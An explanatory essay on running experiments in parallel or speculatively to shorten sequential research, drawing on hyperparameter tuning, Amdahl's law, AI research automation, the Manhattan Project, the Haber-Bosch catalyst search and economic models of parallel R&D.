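# Parallel and speculative experiments as a substitute for sequential research

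## Why experiments wait on one another, and three ways to run them at once

Parallel experimentation is the practice of running several experiments at the same time to finish a research project sooner. It is easy when the experiments are independent. A pottery with ten kilns, for example, can test ten glazes in an afternoon. In much research, though, the design of each experiment depends on the result of the one before, so the project lasts as long as the chain of experiments does, even with many quick-thinking researchers. Engineers, drug developers and computer scientists have all found ways to shorten such chains, usually by running extra experiments, some of which turn out to be useless. How much time the extra experiments save and how soon the money or computing power runs out are now important open questions in AI, where software does a growing part of the research.

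### A chain in machine learning

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, has many adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well. Some settings, called hyperparameters, have to come from the researcher rather than the data. Two examples are the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move at each training step, and the width, which is the number of units in each layer.

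Suppose a team wants to find a good learning rate and a good width for a neural network. It starts with layers of 512 units and trains eight networks, each with a different learning rate. It then uses the best rate to train networks of five different widths, and the one with 2048 units performs best. The team now has to train eight more networks at the new width, because a learning rate that suits 512 units may not suit 2048. According to *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), which covers the widely used training algorithms AdamW and Muon, a rate tuned at 512 units can slow training markedly at 2048 or make it diverge.

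That makes 21 training runs, but only three steps that had to follow one another. The **serial depth** of a project is the number of experiments that must follow one another because each depends on the result of the last, and here (counting each comparison as one experiment) it is three. Each comparison is a **round**: a set of experiments that run at the same time, all of which the team designed before it knew any of their results. **Breadth** is the number of experiments running at the same time, so eight, then five, then eight. If every run takes two days, the project uses 42 days of machine time but only six days of **wall-clock time**, meaning elapsed calendar time, plus whatever the team spends reading results and planning. As a rough formula,

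$$T = D\,(t + a)$$

where $T$ is the wall-clock time, $D$ the serial depth, $t$ the length of a round (which is the length of its slowest run) and $a$ the time for analysis and planning between rounds.

Working in rounds is standard practice. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide for people who train neural networks, recommends picking a goal for each round, designing and running the experiments, learning from the results, deciding whether to adopt the change, and then starting again. One reason to go step by step is that a team that adds several features at once may be unable to tell their effects apart. A team also doesn't always know at the start how many experiments will have to run one after another. If the best learning rate in a round sits at the edge of the range tested, Google advises another study with a wider range, which can't be planned until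 the first study is done.

Researchers sometimes discover that a step in a chain of experiments is unnecessary, as with the retuning step. Under maximal update parametrization (μP), the researcher scales the initial weights and the learning rate with width according to fixed rules. With Adam, the training algorithm from which AdamW derives, doubling the width halves the learning rate that the network actually uses. The base learning rate that the researcher tunes should then stay the best one at every width, so the team can tune a small network and use the same base rate for a larger one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves this for linear networks, a simplified kind, while *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a proof for generic networks as still open.

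In practice the transfer usually works, with exceptions. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for particle-physics calculations, reports that μP made it possible to tune at small size and scale up. It also reports a clear instability when the learning rate was carried over to large networks, possibly because of unusual components in the design. When the transfer works, it shortens the chain from three rounds to two and also reduces the number of runs, whereas breadth always adds runs.

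### Amdahl's law

The classic limit on how much parallel work can speed up a job comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against the view that the future lay in many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production runs went to data-management housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Halving it would leave a fifth of the original work in sequence, so the whole job could go at most five times faster. Even the unlikely cut to a third would raise that limit only to about seven times.

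Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

where $s$ is the share of the work that nobody can split and $N$ is the number of processors, or, for research, the breadth.

A project might take 100 days if the team ran one experiment at a time, with 90 days of independent tests followed by a ten-day training run that needs their results. The team can spread the tests over as many machines as it likes. With ten machines, the tests take nine days and the whole project takes 19, a speed-up of 5.3. With a hundred machines, the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of 9.2. Adding another nine hundred machines saves less than a day and raises the speed-up to 9.9. No number of machines can raise it past ten, because the final run still takes ten days.

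A standard objection to this arithmetic is that it holds the size of the job fixed. People with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, and the part that can be split often grows while the sequential part stays about the same. In an engineering society newsletter's 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel noted that larger problems can make the sequential share negligible. Similarly, a laboratory with a thousand machines can test far more ideas before its ten-day run than a laboratory with ten, and may well end up with a better model. But if it needs the answer to one particular chain of questions, it still has to wait the ten days.

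### Wider rounds, speculative runs and overlap

Amdahl's formula treats the sequential share as fixed, but a research team can sometimes reduce it by rearranging the work so that fewer steps have to wait for earlier ones. The tuning example shows the main ways to do this.

The team could use a **wider round**, testing more alternatives at once so that it needs fewer rounds. It trains all five widths at all eight learning rates instead of fixing a learning rate and then comparing widths. That takes 40 runs instead of 21, but the project finishes in two days instead of six. The answer is also better, because the step-by-step version compared all five widths at a learning rate chosen for 512 units, which was unfair to the other four. Google's guide calls a setting like the learning rate here a "nuisance hyperparameter", meaning one that the team must tune separately for each candidate to compare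 them fairly.

AI research software uses wider rounds too. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system in which language models plan, code and run machine-learning experiments. An earlier version worked sequentially, but the newer one grows a tree of experiments. At each iteration, it selects several existing experiments to build on, a language model writes a plan and code for each follow-up, and all the follow-ups run at once. Follow-ups still depend on earlier results, so this reduces the serial depth for the same number of experiments but does not eliminate it.

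A **speculative run** is an experiment that starts before an earlier experiment has shown whether it is needed. If our team suspects that 2048 units will perform best, it could start the eight retuning runs at that width while the width comparison is still going. If the guess is right, the project ends after four days instead of six, with the same 21 runs. If it is wrong, the team discards the eight runs and still finishes on the sixth day, provided the machines would otherwise have been idle.

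*Speculative Forking* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that set up software projects, which involves a lot of waiting for commands to run. When the agent meets a risky command, the system can continue the original work while trying a repair in an isolated copy. A discarded repair leaves the retained version unchanged, so a wrong guess wastes only machine time. The system also runs several whole strategies at once and takes the first one that the agent accepts as complete. This changes only the timing and order of the agent's attempts, not the checks it applies.

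**Overlap** means starting a later stage with a provisional result from an earlier stage that is still running. After one day, the team looks at its eight half-trained networks, picks the leading learning rate, and uses it to begin the width comparison. This saves a day if that rate remains the best. If another rate turns out better, the team must either repeat the comparison or accept one made at a slightly wrong setting. Computer designers used a similar method in the 1960s. One of the machines Amdahl compared had "pipelined" arithmetic units that worked on up to three operations at once, each at a different step. But each step in a pipeline passes on a finished intermediate value, whereas a research team that overlaps its stages often works from a result that may still change.

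Speculation helps when a team could start the next experiment now but is waiting to learn which one to run, because the team can guess. When the next experiment needs something the earlier one produces, such as trained weights, guessing doesn't help. Overlap may still work, with the next experiment starting from an unfinished version.

### Seven runs in place of three

If a team runs three successive experiments in order, each with two possible results that call for different next experiments, it needs three rounds and three runs. To finish in one round, it must start the first experiment, both versions of the second, and all four versions of the third, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 runs. The results then show which three runs the team needed, and the other four are wasted.

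As a compromise, the team can run the first experiment together with both versions of the second, then use the results to choose which version of the third to run.

| Schedule | Rounds | Runs | Wasted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One experiment at a time | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| First two steps together, then the third | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All steps at once | 1 | 7 | 4 |

For three steps, the trade looks reasonable. The team gets its answer in a third of the time for 2.3 times the machine cost, and the compromise saves a round for one extra run. The trade gets much worse with longer chains, because running everything at once takes 15 runs for four steps and 1,023 for ten.

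The example also assumes, optimistically, that the team can list both possible results of every experiment in advance and decide what to do after each. Real experiments can crash or produce a curve with an odd kink in it, and the natural next step may be one that nobody would have thought of beforehand. No branch covers that case, so the team again has to wait for the result before choosing the next experiment.

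### Why the question matters for AI

If software can do the work of a researcher, a company can copy it and run it faster than a person thinks, but this does not shorten a training run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which makes 900 times as much thinking, with the growth of computing power unchanged. Most of the five named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and their guesses for the overall pace of progress ranged from 2 to 20 times the present one. By Amdahl's formula, those guesses imply that between a twentieth and a half of the work would not speed up at all. The sample is tiny, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were.

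The formula for $T$ shows why. Suppose a project has ten rounds, each with five days of training and two days of thought, for a total of 70 days. Researchers who think 30 times faster would cut the total to just under 51 days, a speed-up of only 1.4. Faster researchers make much more difference when runs are short and coding is slow, and the people Forethought interviewed did expect larger gains on small experiments than on large ones.

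The labour side of the scenario looks less remote now than it did at the time of the interviews, in March 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a recurring test in which its Claude models must make a small training program run faster by repeatedly rewriting and timing it. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was. The company also reports a case of Amdahl's law in its own work, where AI now writes so much of the code that human review has become a bottleneck.

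Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms. In a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, one of the institute's researchers wrote that recent large runs typically take up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3. Most experiments are far smaller, but even a few runs this long make a chain of experiments slow, no matter how good the researchers are.

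When individual experiments can't be shortened, the obvious remedy is to run more of them at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, accepts that more computing power allows more streams of experiments, but holds that shortening each stream takes technical advances such as faster chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes two constraints: a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and each new generation of AI may need months of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also list computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks. A laboratory that runs more experiments at once needs more processors for them, in addition to those used by the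 AI researchers that design the experiments.

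## The Manhattan Project: several routes to the bomb pursued together

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is probably the best-known case of an organisation running several lines of development at once to save time. In 1942 its leaders knew of several ways to make the material for a bomb but could not tell which would work. They also feared, wrongly, that Germany was ahead. So they funded most of the methods at the same time, and the results were useful in ways nobody had planned.

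### Four candidates and no favourite

A fission bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons as they do, so that the reaction spreads. The project knew of two. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and behaves chemically just like the rest, so the only way to extract it is to exploit a slight difference in mass. Plutonium is easier to separate, but somebody first has to make it from uranium in a nuclear reactor, and in early 1942 nobody had built a working one. The main candidates were:

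- gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, so that the lighter atoms get through slightly more easily
- electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium and the lighter atoms curve more sharply
- the centrifuge, which spins the gas
- plutonium from a reactor, with graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons

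All the uranium enrichment methods had problems. The physicist Ernest Lawrence had produced only small enriched samples with the electromagnetic method at Berkeley. According to the Department of Energy's *More Uranium Research*, the centrifuge method looked likely to need tens of thousands of machines, and nobody had a barrier for gaseous diffusion that would survive the corrosive gas.

On 23 May 1942 the responsible committee recommended building pilot plants and planning production for all four methods. James Conant, who was in charge of the government's wartime research with Vannevar Bush, had already explained why in a letter to Bush. The methods looked equally promising, he wrote, but unforeseen delays could easily make one of them six months or a year slower than another. If they dropped some now, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

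Changes in expert opinion over the following months suggest that Conant was right not to trust an early choice. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short history, describes how one committee considered backing only Lawrence's method until Conant dissuaded it. On 12 November the project's military committee cancelled the centrifuge, whose test models kept breaking apart from vibration, and moved the other three methods straight to full-scale plants. By early December a review committee had ranked gaseous diffusion first and concluded that Lawrence's method could not produce enough uranium to matter. Conant disagreed, because it was the only method that might deliver a bomb in 1944. They compromised on a medium-sized plant for Lawrence's electromagnetic method, and President Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December, along with heavy water plants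 in case graphite failed.

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over in September 1942, had another reason to pursue several routes at once. In October the Chicago scientists told him that they knew how much material a bomb would need only to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. He also refused to wait for one step to finish before starting the next. On 1 December, the day before Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, he told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building plutonium facilities.

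### The cost of breadth

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the project's spending through 1945, with a breakdown from Hewlett and Anderson's official history.

| Plant or activity | Purpose | Cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Gaseous diffusion | 512 |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic separation | 478 |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Thermal diffusion (added in 1944) | 16 |
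| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 |
| Clinton Laboratories, Oak Ridge | Experimental reactor and plutonium separation | 27 |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for graphite | 27 |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 |
| Oak Ridge headquarters and utilities | Shared services | 156 |
| Raw materials | Mostly uranium | 103 |
| Other research and development | | 70 |
| Government overhead | | 37 |
| **Total** | | **1,890** |

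The total is about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Gosling gives a higher figure for the whole project, about $2.2 billion in dollars of the time.

These figures suggest that a project using only uranium, without Hanford and the Clinton Laboratories, would have cost roughly $1,473 million, and one using only plutonium, without the three uranium plants, roughly $884 million. Pursuing both materials therefore cost about 1.3 times as much as uranium alone and 2.1 times as much as plutonium alone. Both ratios are probably a little low, since a project with one material would also have saved on shared services.

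Nearly three quarters of the money went to building plants and similar one-off costs, and the rest to running them. At K-25, the share for building was 89%. Dropping a method therefore saved a lot only if the leaders did it early, as they did with the centrifuge. By the time they knew how well K-25 worked, they had already paid for most of it.

### Three rivals in a row

Both uranium plants ran into difficulties. Y-12 separated uranium in "racetracks", large loops of magnets and vacuum tanks. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the first racetrack, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. By the end of February 1944 the second had made about 200 grams of uranium that was 12% uranium-235, enough for samples but not for a bomb. K-25 still had no satisfactory barrier.

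The project solved this by combining the methods instead of treating them as competitors. In late summer 1943 it had already decided that K-25 would enrich uranium to only around 50% and pass the material to Y-12 for finishing. This allowed the builders to leave out the most troublesome part of K-25.

In late April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to Groves about another method, thermal diffusion, which separates uranium in tall steam-heated columns. Bush and Conant had passed it over in 1942 because they thought it would take too long to contribute, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was useful as a first step, because a racetrack handles a fixed amount of uranium a day and collects more uranium-235 when the feed contains more of it. Groves gave a contractor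 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's, and took the steam from K-25's nearly finished power station. The plant, called S-50, cost less than 1% of the project's total.

By February 1945 the production committee expected that the best order for enriching uranium would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. K-25's performance in April confirmed this. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was enriched in sequence by methods that had once been competing alternatives, including one that the project's leaders had rejected three years earlier.

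### The back-up that became the main design

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. The simplest was the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material into another. The laboratory gave it top priority and concentrated on a plutonium version, because that design would be easy to adapt to uranium. As a back-up, a small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. An even smaller group studied a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

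The laboratory's first plutonium came in tiny amounts from a particle accelerator at Berkeley. The first samples from the Oak Ridge reactor arrived in April 1944, and their atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of the earlier material. The stray neutrons would set off the chain reaction before the gun had brought the two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. Further measurements until July confirmed the result. The project now had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and not enough uranium for the gun design.

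Oppenheimer was able to reorganise Los Alamos around implosion in two weeks because the back-up group had been at work for more than a year and had important results, including suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann in autumn 1943. He also kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun. On 18 July he wrote to Groves that work on purifying plutonium for the gun should stop, but in a way that would let the laboratory restart it within the next month and lose no more than a month. Oppenheimer's team probably froze the implosion design at the end of February 1945, and tested it in New Mexico on 16 July.

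### Lenfle's reading

Lenfle (2011) argues in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that the Manhattan Project reached a dead end in mid-1944 and recovered by combining options (the uranium plants), moving people from one to another (gun to implosion) and adding an option it had rejected (thermal diffusion). Until then, in Lenfle's account, the project had behaved like a contest, in which managers list the options at the start, fund several and later keep the best. Earlier writers had mostly described parallel work this way since the economist Richard Nelson used the bomb as an example in 1959, and Lenfle argues that they missed how the project recovered. In computing, the simplest form of such a contest is **best-of-N**, which means running N independent attempts and keeping the best, with no exchange of results between them.

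The argument seems right, although Lenfle separates the two periods too sharply. Gosling dates the decision to make K-25 a feeder for Y-12 to late summer 1943, almost a year before the crisis.

Lenfle also explains that the three uranium plants could be combined because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment, so the output of one could feed another. He thinks this required no changes to production, which again oversimplifies a little, since the engineers had to redesign and refit parts of Y-12 to take K-25's weakly enriched material. But his explanation gives a useful general condition, which is that two branches can be combined only if one can use what the other produces. The gun and implosion designs did not fit together in this way, so Oppenheimer could only move people and knowledge between them. Even that needed staff who could change jobs quickly and leaders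 who knew how every branch was doing.

Lenfle and Loch (2010) argue in *Lost Roots* that project management as a discipline favours a phased approach, in which a team fixes the goal at the outset and has to pass a review before each new phase. The Manhattan Project and the first ballistic missile projects broke these rules by combining parallel trials with trial and error. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes Lenfle and Loch's account of experienced project managers reacting with distaste when they hear the real story in seminars. Lenfle and Loch think the discipline's preference for the phased approach has cut it off from the most novel projects.

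### How much time did it save?

The dates allow only a rough estimate of how long the project would have taken if it had tried one method at a time, and the estimate depends heavily on which method it would have chosen first.

If the leaders had backed the right material from the start, parallel work would have saved almost nothing. The plutonium test and the uranium bomb on Hiroshima came only three weeks apart, on 16 July and 6 August 1945. (Even then, the uranium route consisted of three plants, and it is doubtful that any one of them could have met that date alone.)

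If the project had pursued only the plutonium gun, the leading design at Los Alamos, its scientists would have learned in July 1944 that the design would not work. The uranium route took about 31 months from Roosevelt's approval to Hiroshima. Starting it in July 1944 at the same speed would have produced a bomb in February 1947, a delay of 18 months. Starting implosion from nothing might have been quicker. The back-up group had worked on it for at most 16 months by then, and a whole laboratory could presumably have repeated that work in much less time.

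Conant's guess of six months to a year falls between these cases and seems a reasonable central estimate. It may still be too high, because the methods competed for skilled workers, electronic tubes and generators, and a single method with priority for all of them could have moved faster. Lenfle thinks the bomb would have taken years longer without the time pressure, but he is comparing it with a project that did its fundamental research before starting development. Much of that saving came from building plants during the research rather than from building several kinds of plant.

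Pursuing several routes together took somewhere between 1.3 and 2.1 times the money, but it probably saved the project about six to twelve months and protected it against a much longer delay, which made the extra spending easy to justify in wartime.

### Luck, money and the steps that stayed in order

The Manhattan Project is one case, and people study it because it succeeded. A fair test would include parallel projects that spent as much and produced nothing. Not all the famous successes were managed the same way, either. *When Project Management Meets Design Theory* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2016) compares the bomb with Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile, which also has a reputation as a radical innovation. The Polaris managers concentrated on controlling the design process.

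Parallel branches also protect a project only if they don't all fail together. The Manhattan Project's branches nearly did in the spring and summer of 1944, when both uranium plants were far behind schedule and the plutonium gun design was failing. The project recovered partly because of work it had not funded. Abelson was doing that work for the Navy, and Groves was not up to date on it.

Few organisations could pay for this approach. Groves knew that money would be available as long as the White House backed him, and secrecy spared him most of the usual political arguments. When the Army could not get enough copper for Y-12's magnets, it borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury. In a later chapter, *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, Lenfle and Loch accept that some successes of the period might not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects then served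 national priorities and had fewer competing interests to satisfy. Even with this support, the leaders did not fund everything. They cancelled one of the four original methods within two months of Groves's arrival and gave a second reactor design lower priority than the other plants.

Some steps had to happen in order whatever the budget. Los Alamos could not measure how reactor-made plutonium behaved until a reactor had made some, so it did not discover the fatal problem with the gun until April 1944. A larger budget for bomb design would not have revealed it earlier. Uranium slugs from a reactor had to sit for several weeks to lose some of their radioactivity before anyone could extract the plutonium. The work on implosion also proceeded step by step. *Experimenting in the Unknown* (Gillier and Lenfle, 2019) describes a continuous exchange between theory and experiment in the project, in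 which it was nearly impossible to say which came first.

According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945 and that an earlier delivery was unlikely. The first test took place only 16 days after the end of that period. Bush's report itemised $500 million of spending, and the project eventually spent nearly four times that.

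## Industrial development: how many alternatives to test at the same time

The leaders of the Manhattan Project had a handful of ways to make material for a bomb, and they had the resources to try most of them. A company that needs a new drug or catalyst may have thousands of candidates, so it has to decide how many to test at a time. Testing them one by one can take decades, but testing them all at once is wasteful. Economists and management researchers have studied this choice since the 1950s, and in simple cases they can calculate the best number to test at once.

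### 20,000 tests in 24 reactors

In 1909, according to *Fertilizer out of thin air*, the German chemical company BASF asked Carl Bosch to turn Fritz Haber's laboratory method for making ammonia into an industrial process. Haber combined nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure using a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being consumed. His best catalysts were osmium and uranium. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) explained that neither was suitable because the world's supply of osmium was only a few kilograms, and uranium was expensive and very sensitive to oxygen and water.

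Bosch's assistant Alwin Mittasch led the search for a replacement catalyst, as Flavell-While recounts in *Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch*. The team redesigned Haber's small test reactor to run for long periods, and kept 24 of them running day and night for years. Each test was slow because a useful catalyst had to keep working, and the chemists could check that only by waiting. After 20,000 tests, they had a cheap, durable catalyst made of iron mixed with other substances.

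The first industrial plant began operating in September 1913, according to BASF's *Ammonia synthesis* (2013). If the 20,000 tests took about four years, each one lasted 42 hours on average, and running them all in a single reactor would have taken 96 years.

Mittasch's team was guided by an idea of how the mixtures worked, though. Bosch said that this idea was broadly correct from the very beginning, and he quoted a patent of April 1910 that already describes it. Many of the tests were probably meant to improve a kind of catalyst the team had already found.

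BASF also worked on the hydrogen supply, the catalyst and the full-size reactor at the same time. The reactor's development was harder to speed up with extra tests. The first two large tubes burst after 80 hours because hydrogen had entered the steel and made it brittle. This problem hadn't appeared in the 24 small reactors, because air cooling was enough to protect their outer walls. Bosch's team had to build a large tube, wait for it to fail and examine the pieces, and several of the remedies it tried didn't work. By March 1911 the team had a reactor with a thin inner lining and an outer jacket full of small holes, through which the hydrogen could escape.

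Chemists now automate this kind of search. BASF claims that its subsidiary hte, which tests many catalysts at once, can find new ones up to 100 times faster than was possible a few years earlier. Some of that gain presumably comes from automation rather than the number of reactors.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

While at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson studied parallel development in the 1950s. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that the case for it was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which approach was best, and could build prototypes for little money compared with the whole system.

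Two years later he published a small example, which Scherer explains and criticises in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011). The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish a good one if there is one.

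The table shows the expected results. The last column adds $1 million for every month the project takes, which is the value Nelson put on time.

| Prototypes | Cost ($ million) | Months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

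The second prototype costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average in later development, because it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 40% to 64%. The third saves time but no money, and the fourth isn't worth its cost. This fits a broader conclusion of the RAND research, summarised by Lenfle, that the benefit of an extra trial falls quickly after the first three or four.

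The last row of the table is Scherer's addition. It shows the plan of building one prototype and starting another only if the first is poor, which Nelson had overlooked. This is the cheapest plan. Building two prototypes at once costs $7.6 million more but saves 15 months, so it is better if saving a month is worth more than about half a million dollars.

Scherer also objects to treating delay as a fixed monthly charge. A sponsor who finishes late loses the benefit that the product would have brought in the meantime, so a more valuable product justifies more parallel work. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed that saving time costs money. He insisted in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer thinks Schriever had overheads in mind, which mount up for as long as a project lasts.

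*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) examines how managers make this decision in practice, using real projects and a computer simulation. It compares parallel work with a sequential strategy, in which the manager commits to the most promising approach and turns to another only if it fails. Abernathy and Rosenbloom found that managers could collect the cost figures they needed for a sound choice, and that ignoring those figures was expensive.

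### The square-root rule

With more candidates, the team can also test them in batches. Suppose exactly one of $N$ candidates works, and the team has no reason to prefer any of them. Each test costs $c$ and always gives the right answer. Each round of tests delays the project, at a cost of $d$. The team tests $n$ candidates per round and stops after the round that includes the one that works.

The complete plan has $N/n$ rounds. The right candidate is equally likely to be in any of them, so the team needs $(N/n + 1)/2$ rounds on average. It pays for $n$ tests in each round, which makes $(N + n)/2$ tests on average. The expected cost is therefore

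$$C(n) = c\,\frac{N+n}{2} + d\,\frac{N/n+1}{2}$$

Adding one more candidate to each round raises the cost of testing by $c/2$ and lowers the cost of delay by about $dN/(2n^2)$. The total is lowest where these are equal, which gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{dN}{c}}$$

For 100 candidates, with a round of delay costing the same as a test, the best number is ten.

| Candidates per round | Average rounds | Average tests | Total cost (in tests) |
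|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 101 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 52.5 | 63 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 55 | 60.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 60 | 63 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |

Testing ten candidates at a time instead of one saves 45 rounds and adds only 4.5 tests. Testing 100 at a time instead of ten saves another 4.5 rounds but adds 45 tests. The first increase is worthwhile almost regardless of what delay costs, but the second makes sense only for a team in a great hurry. The team doesn't need to know its costs precisely, because testing five or 20 at a time costs only about 4% more than testing ten.

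Because of the square root, the best number to test at once changes slowly. Delay has to become 100 times as expensive before the team should test ten times as many candidates at once. If the list grows from 100 to 10,000 candidates with the same costs, the team should test 100 at a time, but the search takes 50.5 rounds on average instead of 5.5.

### Unequal batches

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) solves a more general version of this problem, in which some candidates are more likely than others and batches can differ in size. The team should test the most likely candidates first. When all candidates are equally likely, the first batch should be the largest. For the 100 candidates above, the paper's formula gives 13 batches that shrink from about 14 candidates to one. This lowers the expected cost only slightly, from 60.5 with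 equal batches to about 60.

A 1966 calculation by Scherer produced the opposite pattern. Each project had a 5% chance of success, and the sponsor wanted a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule had 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The two results differ because Loch and colleagues include a cost for every round of delay, which makes an early success worth paying for. Scherer's sponsor only had to meet a deadline, so it could start with few projects and might not need the later ones. Scherer also found that modest departures from the best schedule added little to the cost.

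Scherer's later calculations suggest that most of the benefit comes from splitting the work once. He assumed that each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and that a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If the company had to run all its trials together, the most profitable number was 108, which gave a 66% chance of success. It did much better with two batches of 87 trials, running the second only if the first failed. The chance of success rose to 83%, and the search took five months longer on average. A third and a fourth batch added little profit. Scherer assumed that the company learned nothing from its failures, so splitting the trials helped only because the company could skip the second batch if the first succeeded.

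Better testing technology can raise or lower the best batch size. Loch and colleagues describe drug companies that used to make and test five to ten compounds per round. When automation made each test far cheaper, they began testing hundreds or thousands. In car design, computer simulation cut the time for some tests to almost nothing. This favours short rounds with few candidates, because engineers can use each result before choosing the next test. In the square-root formula, a fall in $c$ raises $n$ and a fall in $d$ lowers it. If both fall by the same factor, $n$ stays the same.

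In a 1999 working paper, Loch and colleagues argued that unreliable tests favour large batches, because a noisy result teaches the team less and so gives it less reason to wait for that result. In the published version, *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (2001), they concluded instead that unreliable tests make parallel testing less attractive. A possible reason is that noise lowers the value of every test in a batch, which has much the same effect as making each test more expensive.

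The product's design also affects how many tests are needed. A door with three candidate latches and two candidate locks needs at most five tests if the parts work independently, and the team can test both parts at the same time. If each latch affects each lock, there are six combinations to test. The gap is far larger for products with more parts. Loch and colleagues use the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who has to guess the whole combination faces $100^{10}$ possibilities, but if each dial clicks at the right setting, about 500 tries are enough on average.

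### What more independent attempts buy

So far we have assumed that each candidate either works or fails. But often every candidate works to some degree, and the team wants the best one it can find, as BASF did when improving its iron catalysts. In that case, the simplest parallel method is best-of-N.

Suppose the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. About two thirds of the attempts lie within one standard deviation of the average. The best attempt is, on average, this far above it:

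| Independent attempts | Best result (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

If catalysts score 100 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the best of four catalysts will score about 110 and the best of 1,000 about 132. Each of the last three steps in the table adds seven or eight points, but these steps require 12, 84 and 900 extra attempts, respectively. Dahan and Mendelson (2001) used this kind of extreme-value statistics to study how many prototypes a company should build.

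Extra attempts are worth much more when a few results are far better than the rest. Scherer reports that the most profitable 10% of innovations bring in 48% to 93% of total profits in the samples studied. He simulated this with 40 imaginary dartboards, each with 100 payoffs drawn from a very skewed distribution. The average payoff was $7,032, while the best payoff on each board averaged $334,532, nearly 48 times as much.

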